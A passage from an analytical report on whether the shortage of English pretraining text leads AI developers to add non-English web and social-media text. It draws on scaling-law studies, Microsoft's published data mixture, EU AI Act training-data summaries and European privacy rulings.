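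Suppose that a developer has 10 trillion tokens and trains on them for four epochs, so that R is 3. Then R/R* is 0.2 and 1 − exp(−0.2) is about 0.18. Multiplying by 15 and by 10 trillion gives 27 trillion, so the collection is worth about 37 trillion fresh tokens although the model has processed 40 trillion. Further epochs bring less and less:

| Epochs | Tokens processed | Worth in fresh tokens |
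|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 4 | 40 trillion | 37 trillion |
| 8 | 80 trillion | 66 trillion |
| 16 | 160 trillion | 105 trillion |
| 40 | 400 trillion | 149 trillion |
| no limit | no limit | 160 trillion |

The first few rows have good experimental support. One model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained for four passes over 44 billion unique tokens. Its loss (the average prediction penalty, measured here on text held back from training) was only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained for one pass over 178 billion unique tokens.

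The lower rows are too optimistic because, in the formula, extra epochs eventually stop helping but never do harm. Real models overfit, so they memorise the training text and get worse at predicting other text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in their own runs and chose not to model it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) also reports that loss rises after too many epochs, in models with 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens.

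Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a term for the damage. In the simplest version, a model with N parameters has this loss:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

E is the part that no model could predict. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it processes more text, repeated or not. The last term measures overfitting. It rises with every repeat, and faster for a large model with little unique text. The remaining letters are constants the team fitted to experiments. The best plan is therefore sometimes a bigger model and fewer epochs. With 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computing, the 2023 formula recommended 950 million parameters and seven epochs, while a fuller version of the new formula recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. When Lovelace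 and colleagues trained both, the larger model was clearly better at predicting unseen text. They also found that strong weight decay, which keeps pulling a model's parameters towards zero during training, cut the overfitting constant by about 70%.

Many current models are mixtures of experts, a design that makes the problem worse. These models use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token, while dense models use all of their parameters every time. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes repeating training text as standard practice now that human-written text is running out. It found that mixtures of experts tolerate repetition less well than dense models. Small dense models could repeat their text about eight times with little harm, but comparable mixtures of experts began to perform worse at four repetitions and had fallen behind the dense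 models by 32 repetitions. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the model during training, helped a lot, though no method fully matched fresh text.

All these experiments used models far smaller than commercial ones, so the exact thresholds may not carry over. For dense models, the results consistently show that about four passes do little harm. Developers can also repeat some sources more than others. Jha and colleagues note that GPT-3's training covered its Wikipedia text 3.4 times and Common Crawl less than once. They found that repeating academic papers did less damage when the rest of the collection was fresh web text, but repeating code did just as much. They suggest that the fresh text has to resemble the repeated text in meaning. If so, fresh Hindi essays might reduce overfitting to repeated English essays, but the team did not test other languages.

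### What could replace new English prose

Developers have several alternatives to foreign-language text, and most of them would not bring in another population's outlook on family or religion.

Code is the best-tested filler for scarce English text. Muennighoff and colleagues mixed Python programs into English text in ten proportions and found that code could double the effective number of tokens, even when they tested the models only on natural language. But code is a limited filler because it contains little discussion of cultural questions, such as whether to obey one's parents.

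Synthetic text, which is written by models, could be far more plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. The evidence at the time was that synthetic text worked well for training in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, but that repeated training on model output could make later output more uniform and less realistic. Patel and Han consider it obvious that the leading companies now use synthetic data widely, but did not test whether it can extend a training collection without harming the model. Synthetic text may weaken the claim about the values in a model's answers, because if an existing model with a Western lean rewrites or extends the training text, some of that lean will probably pass into the next model.

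Licensed books offer high-quality text, but there are too few of them. Half of the 10 trillion high-quality tokens in the 2022 estimate came from books, papers and other curated sources, and those 5 trillion tokens are equal to less than 2% of a stock of 300 trillion. Paying people to write is even less practical. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing all day for a year would produce 70 trillion words at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

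According to the same paper, images hold the equivalent of about 300 trillion text tokens and video about 1,350 trillion, which is too little to prevent a bottleneck. Closed platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens, but privacy law, low quality and divided ownership make much of that text unusable.

Reinforcement learning needs less text. The developer has to supply tasks and a way to score the model's attempts, but not written examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning has already produced a lot of progress. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's gains between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, with GPT-4.5 as an exception.

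Finally, developers can learn more from each token. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that models that fill in hidden words in varying orders outperform models that always predict the next word when both must reuse the same text. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) presents combining several models as another way to improve results when data is limited. Selecting better text also helps. Patel and Han trained small models on the public text collections and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Improvements in the collections cut the computing power needed for a given score 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for improvements in design. They warn that this may hold less for large models, which have the capacity to absorb mediocre text.

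### Has scarcity slowed pretraining?

If the leading companies had run out of useful text and found no substitute, pretraining should have stalled. In 2026, Matt Turck, the host of the MAD Podcast, asked Yann Dubois, who co-leads a post-training team at OpenAI, about this. Dubois said he had suspected a data wall about two years earlier, but that "it seems we haven't quite hit it yet", according to an edited transcript, The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*. He added that companies had found various ways around the scarcity of internet data, and that synthetic data can work well when data is limited.

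Dubois's remarks are informed opinion but weak evidence. He declined to describe OpenAI's pretraining, and his main example was a competitor, Anthropic. He inferred from its prices that its models were larger, and from their performance that increasing model size still improved results. He also assumed that internet text is scarce, so his remarks support the view that developers are coping with a shortage, not that none exists.

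In November, OpenAI's chief scientist released better evidence: the company's record of pretraining loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should use this loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. The record covers base models, so post-training does not affect it. A news summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the newest models.

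The timing of the decline in loss is more surprising than its total size. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the record as confirmation that pretraining has not plateaued. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, has since published a curve for Anthropic's models, and it also falls.

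*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), posted on LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that two years of research then produced gains all at once in a model from about March 2026. On that account, a lack of text had little to do with the slow years before 2026, though they might look like a data wall that OpenAI then broke through. There are also doubts about the measurement. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter the scores, and that the company admits its test set is small.

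A larger problem for this question is that the test set consists of OpenAI's own code. A model can get better at predicting code while English essays run short, particularly if its developer has added more code. A loss curve also doesn't show what was in the training data, so non-English text may or may not have contributed to the fall since February. Still, the fall makes it hard to argue that a shortage of any kind has brought pretraining to a halt.

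### The incentive to drop the English filter

Developers already have non-English text, which gives it an advantage over most other substitutes. Anyone who downloads Common Crawl gets all its languages and must take an extra step to remove the non-English text. By Mohri and colleagues' count, this language filter discards 72% of the tokens, more than their filter for repetitive text (55%) or their test for common English words (50%). Skipping the language filter would multiply the available tokens by 3.5.

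One experiment suggests that text removed by filters can help a model with English. Researchers took a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, one of which used only an English filter. They trained models of various sizes on the original sample and on each version, then tested how well the models predicted educational and general text in English. The smallest models did best when trained on filtered text. From 330 million parameters upwards, and with enough training, models trained on the unfiltered sample beat those trained on any of the five versions, including the one with only the English filter.

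Some of the gain may have come from English pages that the filter had wrongly thrown out, so the experiment doesn't show that foreign text teaches a model English. Mohri and colleagues also found that adding documents with their words in random order improved large models, so a text can help a model even if the model learns little from what the writer meant.

Developers are also not yet under economic pressure to train on unfiltered text. The team estimates that training on the full, unfiltered Common Crawl would start to give better results than training on a standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times the compute of the frontier runs of 2025. Below that level, a developer who wants better English performance still has reason to filter, repeat the best text a few times, and fill the gaps with code and synthetic data. Microsoft has reported that it did not use up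 its own web text.

For now, the scarcity of English text probably gives developers a moderate reason to add other languages, which grows stronger as their training runs get larger. It is a better reason to add web pages in general than social media text, which is harder to obtain and probably worse.

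## How much non-English text do developers say they train on?

Outsiders can't easily check whether the leading companies have dropped the English filter, because OpenAI, Google and Meta describe the languages in their training text only in general terms. Some other developers report how much of their training text is multilingual, and in the recent examples below the share ranges from 1.6% to 20%. Of these developers, Microsoft gives the most detailed breakdown, and it left most of its multilingual text unused.

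### Published shares

Most of the figures in the table come from *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (Carranza, Mentzer, Monti and colleagues, 2026), a study by DatologyAI, a company that selects and prepares training text. The last row comes from Microsoft AI's June 2026 technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, which covers a reasoning model and its base model, MAI-Base-1.

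| Model | Year | Parameters | Multilingual share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | 3 billion | 12% |
| LFM-2.5 | 2026 | 1.2 billion | 20% |
| DatologyAI's test models | 2026 | 3 and 8 billion | 7.75% |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 400 billion | 7.75% |
| MAI-Base-1 | 2026 | about 1 trillion | 1.6% (general text only) |

DatologyAI reached 7.75% by raising the share of multilingual text in steps. Its test models processed 650 billion tokens with 5% multilingual text, then 250 billion with 10%, then 100 billion with 20%. That makes 77.5 billion multilingual tokens out of a trillion, or about 6 billion for each of 13 languages. Trinity Large had the same overall share in a run of 17 trillion tokens, so about 1.3 trillion of its tokens were multilingual.

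These figures can't show whether developers are using more non-English text than they used to. They don't cover both an older and a newer model from any one developer, and the models differ greatly in size and purpose. Microsoft's figure also leaves out some non-English text that other developers may count.

A company could report training on many more languages without using any more non-English text. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. They raised the number of non-English languages from 25 to 400 but kept English at 40% of the text, so the non-English share was 60% every time.

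Even a share of tokens is a rough measure, because a developer who switched tokenizers could change a language's reported share without changing the text. FineWeb2, a public collection of non-English web pages, has 22.1 million documents in Hindi and 15.2 million in Bengali. Using the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, Carranza and colleagues counted 25.1 billion tokens in the Hindi documents and 38.7 billion in the Bengali ones. The Bengali pages may be longer, but the tokenizer probably also cuts Bengali script into smaller pieces.

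Tokens in a language also don't necessarily come from people who speak it. Carranza and colleagues tested machine translation as a source of extra Hindi, Bengali and Arabic text. Translations of randomly chosen English documents helped only slightly, while translations of high-quality ones improved test scores by an average of 5.09% over the untreated collection. DatologyAI's full collection of 20 trillion tokens includes more than 8 trillion that models generated, some of them in languages other than English. A Hindi essay about choosing a career that was translated from an American one adds to the Hindi share, but it may well keep the American author's view of what children owe their parents. The claim about data exhaustion depends on text that people in other cultures wrote themselves, and a published language share may include a good deal of translated or model-generated text.

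### What went into MAI-Base-1

Microsoft's report avoids that last difficulty because the company used no model-generated text in pretraining and tried to remove it from the pages it collected. The report also gives the size of each source next to the amount used, so readers can see what Microsoft chose to leave out.

MAI-Base-1 is a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters, of which about 35 billion are active for each token. Microsoft pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens. In the table below, unique tokens are those left after Microsoft removed duplicates. The number of epochs is the training tokens divided by the unique tokens, so 0.06 epochs means Microsoft used 6% of the collection.

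| Source | Share of mixture | Training tokens (trillions) | Unique tokens (trillions) | Average epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 54.6% | 16.4 | 7.4 | 2.22 |
| Science and engineering | 15.8% | 4.7 | 2.2 | 2.17 |
| Mathematics | 5.4% | 1.6 | 0.3 | 5.28 |
| Books and journals | 3.1% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.65 |
| PDFs | 4.7% | 1.4 | 2.7 | 0.53 |
| Web text | 14.9% | 4.5 | 8.1 | 0.55 |
| General multilingual text | 1.6% | 0.5 | 8.1 | 0.06 |
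| Total | 100% | 30.0 | 29.2 | 1.03 |

Microsoft ran short of mathematics, which it repeated more than five times on average, but not of ordinary prose. It had 8.1 trillion tokens of web text, presumably mostly English, and used the equivalent of 4.5 trillion. It could have added 3.6 trillion more tokens from the web and 1.3 trillion from PDFs before having to repeat either collection as a whole. This is only one run at one company, but it is direct evidence against the first step of the claim at the scale of 30 trillion tokens.

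The 1.6% is a lower limit on the non-English share. When a dataset fits several categories, Microsoft counts it in the first matching row, so a French physics collection counts as science. Non-English code documentation, books and PDFs may also be in other rows. Microsoft doesn't say how much of this text there is. If a tenth of the science, mathematics, books and PDFs were in other languages, that would add about 0.9 trillion tokens and bring the non-English share to about 4.5%. But physics in French would probably do little to change a model's advice about families, so the row for general text is more relevant here.

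How far could the share rise if Microsoft used everything in that row? Suppose that it trained on all 8.1 trillion multilingual tokens once and left the other rows as they were:

8.1 ÷ (30.0 − 0.5 + 8.1) = 8.1 ÷ 37.6 ≈ 21.5%

The run would be about 25% longer and would need about 25% more computing power for a model of the same size. If Microsoft instead kept the run at 30 trillion tokens by cutting other sources, the multilingual share would be 27%. The ceiling also assumes a single pass. With two passes over the multilingual text, the share would be 35% of a run of 45.7 trillion tokens. A larger crawl or a deal with a social media company would raise the share further.

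For questions about values, multilingual text's share of the whole mixture may be misleading, because more than half of the mixture is code, and a model learns what people say about careers and parents mostly from general prose. Within the rows for web text and general multilingual text, the multilingual share is about 10% now and would be 64% at the ceiling. A change that looks moderate in the full table could therefore be large in the kind of text that discusses obedience, religion or divorce.

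Most of that extra text would not come from India or the Arab world, however. Microsoft doesn't break its multilingual text down by language, but the 13 languages that Carranza and colleagues took from FineWeb2 give an idea of what the web offers. Together they hold about 3.7 trillion tokens:

| Language | Tokens (billions) | Share of the 13 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 1,005 | 27% |
| Chinese | 743 | 20% |
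| German | 407 | 11% |
| Japanese | 404 | 11% |
| Spanish | 352 | 9% |
| French | 306 | 8% |
| Portuguese | 160 | 4% |
| Indonesian | 102 | 3% |
| Arabic | 64 | 2% |
| Korean | 60 | 2% |
| Vietnamese | 48 | 1% |
| Bengali | 39 | 1% |
| Hindi | 25 | 0.7% |

If Microsoft's 8.1 trillion tokens had the same composition, about 55 billion of them would be Hindi. Even at the ceiling, Hindi would make up roughly 0.15% of the training run. A general increase in non-English web text would mainly add Russian, Chinese, German and Japanese, so it might not move a model in any clear direction on the Inglehart-Welzel map. A developer who wanted much more Hindi would have to look beyond collections like this one, and social media would be an obvious source.

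After the main run, Microsoft trained the model on another 3.55 trillion tokens in a stage it calls mid-training. It raised the share of science and mathematics to 35%, kept code at 55% and left 10% for everything else. If the remaining sources kept their relative sizes, general multilingual text fell to about 0.7% of the mixture.

### Why developers choose small shares

Microsoft did not set the share of multilingual text directly. It trained several thousand small models on different mixtures and looked for the one with the lowest score on this formula:

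target = 0.5 × coding + 0.175 × science and engineering + 0.175 × mathematics + 0.1 × general knowledge + 0.05 × multilingual

Each term is an average prediction penalty on text held back from training, adjusted so that the categories are comparable. Coding has ten times the weight of multilingual text. If a new mixture lowered the multilingual penalty by 0.05 but raised the coding penalty by 0.01, the first change would improve the target by 0.0025 and the second would worsen it by 0.005, so Microsoft's search would score the new mixture as worse.

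The score also depends on the choice of test text. Microsoft's example for the multilingual category is conversations between people and earlier AI models. Posts in Hindi or Arabic would improve the score only as far as they helped to predict such conversations or text in another category. The formula does not separately measure cultural knowledge, such as how people in Lucknow argue about marriage.

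Under a formula like this, languages compete for a training run's fixed budget. Every token of Indonesian either replaces a token of something else or requires extra computing power. Developers have also long worried about a "curse of multilinguality", in which a model that learns more languages gets worse at each of them. If that happens, a developer has reason to leave some languages out even when computing power is plentiful, whereas competition for the budget matters less as budgets grow.

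Foroutan and colleagues trained models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters to separate the effect of adding English from the effect of having less text in other languages. In one set of runs, they fixed the total at 100 billion tokens and varied the English share from 0 to 100%, so more English meant less of everything else. Average performance on the other 29 languages stayed fairly stable until English reached about 40%, then worsened. In the other set, they fixed the non-English text at 90 billion tokens and added English on top. English could then make up 60% of the mixture without harming performance in the other languages. The decline in the first set therefore came mainly from having too little text in those languages, and there was little sign that English interfered with them.

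Their experiment with 25 to 400 languages tested whether other languages harm English. When each language appeared in proportion to the text available, the English penalty was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When the researchers gave rare languages extra weight, it rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707, and benchmark scores changed by less than the margin of error. Starting with English and adding other languages later made no lasting difference to the non-English results.

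So a developer with spare computing power could probably add a lot of non-English text without harming the model's English. This removes one technical objection to the second step of the claim. But the models were small, they were trained on web text that others had already filtered, and 40 billion tokens of English is far less than a commercial model is trained on. Foroutan and colleagues tested prediction and benchmark performance, so the steady English results don't show that the models' values in English stayed the same.

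The DatologyAI study suggests that developers may see little need to add so much non-English text. Carranza and colleagues trained models on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in another language. Better selection of the English half improved scores in 12 of the 13 other languages, by 3.9% on average. When they also prepared the text in the other language with methods designed for that language, scores were 16.9% higher than with the untreated mixture. The better non-English text also raised English scores by about 1.2%. Developers can therefore improve the text they have instead of collecting more, and some of what a model learns in English carries over to other languages.

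In the larger test, 77.5 billion multilingual tokens were enough to match or beat several models trained with much more computing power. The 3-billion-parameter model did better than LFM-2.5, which was trained with about ten times as much computation and a 20% multilingual share. DatologyAI sells this kind of data preparation, so an independent replication would be useful. If 77.5 billion tokens are enough, Microsoft's half a trillion general multilingual tokens are plentiful, even though they make up only 1.6% of its mixture.

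These shares were enough for school science questions, general knowledge and reading comprehension. None of the three benchmarks tests whether a model understands how families in different countries settle a dispute. A 7.75% share might be too little for a model to learn such things, but a company that judges its multilingual text by scores like these has no reason to notice.

Both sets of experiments also used much smaller models than MAI-Base-1, and Microsoft found that the best mixture can change with model size. In an earlier generation of models, it compared a mixture heavy in science with one heavy in code. In small models, the science-heavy mixture was better at predicting science text. In a model with 23 billion active parameters, trained on about 20 trillion tokens, it led for the first half of training and then fell behind. Microsoft suspects the cause was two science sources with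 little variety, which had a weight of 11.8% in one mixture and 0.3% in the other. If larger models gain more from varied text, Microsoft may have more reason to use the remaining 8.1 trillion multilingual tokens in bigger runs. That would fit Mohri and colleagues' finding that large models benefit from text that filters normally discard, but Microsoft has not reported testing whether the best mix of languages changes with model size.

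### What European law asks

Microsoft published its mixture voluntarily, but the EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for these summaries. One of its stated aims is to let companies that build on a model judge the diversity of the data and protect linguistic and cultural diversity.

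The form has a field where developers should describe the "linguistic characteristics" of the training data, with particular attention to the EU's official languages, which do not include Hindi or Chinese. Another field covers national, regional or demographic features, but only where the information is readily available, relevant and feasible to provide.

For websites that a company has crawled itself, the form asks for a comprehensive description, including the type of site, such as social media or forums, and the geography and language of the content. The company must also list the top 10% of all domains by amount of content supplied. Small and medium-sized firms need only list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

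Under a separate heading for user data, a company must answer yes or no on whether it trained on people's interactions with the model and whether it used data from its other services, which can include social media platforms. If it used data from those services, it must describe them in general terms. It doesn't have to say how much user data it used or what languages the data was in.

That omission is deliberate. To protect trade secrets, the Commission does not require "the exact mix and composition of data sources". For the amount of text, a company ticks one of three boxes: less than a billion tokens, a billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. MAI-Base-1's actual run of 30 trillion tokens and the hypothetical run of 37.6 trillion both belong in the top box, so its general multilingual share could rise from 1.6% to 21.5% without changing the company's answer.

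The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the rules began. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What the companies answered

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the data as multilingual, "with strong English coverage" and substantial representation of other languages. It lists kinds of site instead of domain names, including research repositories, government resources, "community and general-interest sites" and "region-specific portals". A Hindi discussion forum or an English gardening site could fall under either of the last two, so these categories don't identify a site's language. OpenAI also reports using models to produce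 extra text in languages where data is scarce. It says it did not train on users' interactions with the model itself, but did train on interactions with its other services, including ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool.

According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's training text aims for "broad topical, geographic, linguistic, and format coverage". The same phrase appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* and *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, so readers can't tell from it how much the training mixture changed between these models.

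For the Gemini 3 Pro family, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) refers to a breadth of languages "representative of the internet in general". If Google meant each language's share of the text, most of its web text would be non-English, as in Common Crawl. But the phrase may only mean that Google included the languages people use online. Google describes the sites it crawled as educational, governmental, legal and research sites, but doesn't name any. It also trains on data from users of its products, such as their chats with Gemini. The summary covers the whole family, including several models that Google released later.

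Meta is the most open about social media. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Muse Spark, lists publicly shared Facebook and Instagram posts among the sources. It describes the languages as "Multiple languages and geographies, including EU official languages". Where the form asks for the main domains, Meta refers readers to a page about its crawlers. On its general page about training data, Meta says that public content from its products helps its models behave in a way "aligned with people's expectations", a reason unrelated to any shortage of English text. Meta doesn't say whose expectations it means, or how many of the posts are in Hindi, Portuguese or Indonesian.

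According to Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5, the company's crawlers collected data from March 2024 to July 2026. Anthropic (2026) writes that they may encounter "most forms of publicly available online data", which could include social media but doesn't mention it by name.

xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* gives public material from the internet as the main source and describes some of the company's other public datasets as "in various different languages". Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* points out that the summary reports using all six kinds of source on the Commission's form, including user data. Maynard also finds that the size bands often group very different models together.

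The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has been collecting and grading these documents. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) describe its method, which scores each summary on 242 points, 46 of them about crawled data and 14 about user data. In January 2026 they could find only five summaries. A few days after enforcement began, the Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported mostly C grades for transparency and C− to D for usefulness. The Lab found no company that named the websites it had crawled. It mentions that Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, and that Anthropic's summary has no information on crawled domains that could help settle whether it did.

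Coverage has improved since then. By December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries and 46 models that the Lab believes should have one. MiniMax was the only Chinese company with a summary in August, but DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance now have them too. Quality has not improved as much. GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and DeepSeek-V4 has a D+ for both. The best grades went to smaller projects such as Pleias and the Swiss model Apertus, which shows that developers can use the form to write a useful summary if they want to. The AI Office is investigating whether companies have complied.

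Stricter enforcement would help with the disclosure of domain names, which companies are explicitly required to list on the form. But a company can answer every question fully without giving the share of its training data in each language, so enforcement would not produce those figures.

### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

California also has a disclosure law, AB 2013, which since 1 January 2026 has required developers of generative AI systems available in the state to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI filed a federal lawsuit to block it. The company argues that the law violates the Fifth Amendment by forcing it to reveal trade secrets, and the First by forcing it to speak against its will, according to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026). In January 2026 the case was at an early stage, and California had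 not yet enforced the law.

Sokhansanj considers the law modest on its face. If courts accepted that even a high-level summary reveals protected secrets, a law requiring companies to disclose each language's share of their training data would be even harder to defend. The public would get more summaries if xAI lost, but they might be no more specific than what companies already publish. Meta's training-data page has headings for sources, amounts, personal information, synthetic data and dates of collection, but none for languages. It gives the amount of data as "trillions of tokens".

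### Would a move to foreign social media show up?

Suppose a company replaced a tenth of the English web text in its next model's training data with Hindi and Arabic social media posts. Whether an outsider could detect the change from the published documents would depend on how the company got the posts.

If a company crawled a platform, the platform should appear in the list of domains, provided that the company supplied one and the platform was large enough to make the top 10%. The domain name would still not show the language, because people post on facebook.com in English as well as Hindi. The description of crawled content could show it, since the form asks about both language and type of site, but a phrase such as "region-specific portals" doesn't identify any language.

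If the company licensed the posts from the platform, the form requires much less. The company has to confirm that it has licensing agreements and tick whether they cover text, images, audio or video, but it doesn't have to name the platform or describe the content. It has to name a dataset from another kind of supplier only if the dataset's use is already public, although it must then describe the dataset's general content and languages.

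If the company owned the platform, the posts would count as user data. Its summary would show when it first used them, because its answer on user data would change from no to yes, but wouldn't show if it later used more. Meta already answers yes and names Facebook and Instagram, so it could train its next model on many times more Hindi posts and publish the same summary.

A table like Microsoft's would reveal more, particularly if the company published one for each new model. Readers could easily see a rise in general multilingual text from, say, 1.6% to 10%. But Microsoft's table has no row for social media and no breakdown by language, and the company withholds its full list of datasets and suppliers, partly for competitive reasons. Readers would know that the model had trained on more multilingual text, but not which languages it was in or whether it came from newspapers or social media.

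## What is in non-English social media, and who can train on it?

Social media is an obvious source of extra text in languages such as Hindi, but a few companies control the posts, and the rules for using them vary by country. The people who post most are also not typical of the people around them, and a developer's filters would remove much of what they wrote before training.

### How much text the platforms hold

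The blog Educating Silicon (2024) estimated the size of several platforms by multiplying the number of posts by their average length. For Facebook, it assumed 6 trillion posts of 17.5 words each:

6 trillion posts × 17.5 words ÷ 0.75 words per token = 140 trillion tokens

There could be as few as 2 trillion posts, which would give about 47 trillion tokens. The other estimates are just as rough. The one for X, for example, relies on a daily count of tweets from 2014.

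| Text | Main holders | Tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook posts | Meta | 140 |
| Weibo posts | Weibo | 38 |
| X posts over ten years, without bots | X | 11 |
| Speech in YouTube videos | Google | 7 |
| Speech in TikTok videos | TikTok | 4.9 |
| Stored private messages | Meta, Tencent and others | 650 |
| Stored email | Google and others | 1,200 |

Private messages and email make up about 90% of this text. The blog describes them, along with Facebook posts, as off limits to responsible companies. Its figure of 140 trillion tokens for Facebook does not separate posts that anyone can read from posts that only friends can see, so the amount of public text there could be much smaller.

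The table does not include forums. Reddit alone has billions of posts and comments, but many smaller forums are ordinary websites, so developers may already have their text from web crawls. Common Crawl does not contain X, however. Video transcripts would add only about 12 trillion tokens, though they might include people who talk online but seldom write.

Villalobos and colleagues also estimated how much text search engines can't reach. They put the whole web at 3,100 trillion tokens, about six times the amount in Google's index, and estimated that people uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024. For both estimates, they assumed that the average internet user produces the same amount of text in every country, so the totals can't be used to estimate how much of it is in Hindi or Arabic.

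Weibo is the only platform in the table with one dominant language. Its estimated 38 trillion tokens are about 50 times the Chinese text in FineWeb2, the public web collection, although FineWeb2 is filtered and the Weibo estimate counts unfiltered text. If just 0.1% of Facebook's text were in Hindi, that would be 140 billion tokens, more than five times the Hindi in FineWeb2.

### The companies that own the posts

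Several companies that hold these posts also train language models. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram, Threads and WhatsApp. X and xAI, which develops Grok, belong to the same group. In China, ByteDance runs the video app Douyin and Tencent runs the messaging app WeChat. Naver hosts many of South Korea's blogs and forums, and VK runs a large Russian social network. Telegram's public channels have big audiences in Russian, Persian and Arabic.

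Companies that own social media posts do not always train on them. Naver was early to do so, reporting in 2021 that it had trained its Korean model HyperCLOVA mostly on text from its own services, including blogs, forums and reader comments. Meta started later, at least for its main models. Educating Silicon quotes a report that Meta used no user data for Llama 3 in 2024, whereas the company's summary for Muse Spark lists public Facebook and Instagram posts.

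### What European law allows

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any post that contains personal data, even if the post is public. A company needs a legal basis to use that data, such as consent or "legitimate interest". Legitimate interest lets a company use the data without consent if its interest outweighs the rights of the people concerned, who can still object.

Meta chose legitimate interest as its legal basis for training on public posts by adults in the EU. In March 2024 it told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which supervises many US technology companies in Europe, about the plan. According to the DPC (2025), Meta paused the plan that June after the regulator raised concerns. In December, the EU's data protection authorities issued a joint opinion that legitimate interest could justify such training, as Agence Europe reported. Meta then added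 safeguards, including longer notice, an easier objection form and measures to remove identifying details, and began training on 27 May 2025.

Meta's plan covered posts, comments and people's conversations with its AI. According to heise online's *Meta Platforms feeds its AI with data from European customers*, Meta promised to leave out users' private messages to each other and public posts from accounts registered to under-18s. People could also keep their old posts out by making them private.

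A German consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction against Meta's AI training, but the court refused four days before the training began. It held that Meta's plan complied with the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, according to the law firm Freshfields (2025). The privacy group noyb lists one of its complaints against Meta as lost, after a decision by Ireland's Data Protection Commission in March 2026.

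Not all regulators agreed with this outcome. In *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training*, Malta's regulator, the IDPC, argued that people had shared their posts to socialise, and that training AI on them might not be compatible with that purpose. It also questioned whether Meta needed all public content, however irrelevant or sensitive.

LinkedIn also began training AI on EU users' data on 3 November 2025. It uses profile details, posts, articles, comments and CVs from job applications, but not private messages or salary data, according to The Brussels Times' *LinkedIn to use data from its users in the EU*. The DPC (2025) persuaded the company to use less personal data from a shorter period and saw no need to intervene further for the time being, but stated that it "has not approved, or found compliant" the training. Users can opt out at any time, but Luxembourg's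 regulator, the CNPD, warned them in *LinkedIn and your data* (2025) to do so before the start date because a trained model cannot unlearn their data.

As one of its concessions, LinkedIn agreed to filter out potentially sensitive information, such as posts about trade unions, from certain pages and groups. European law also treats religious beliefs, political opinions and sexual orientation as sensitive. If platforms filter for those subjects too, models may train on many European posts about holidays and job changes but few that reveal people's values, such as posts about religion or divorce.

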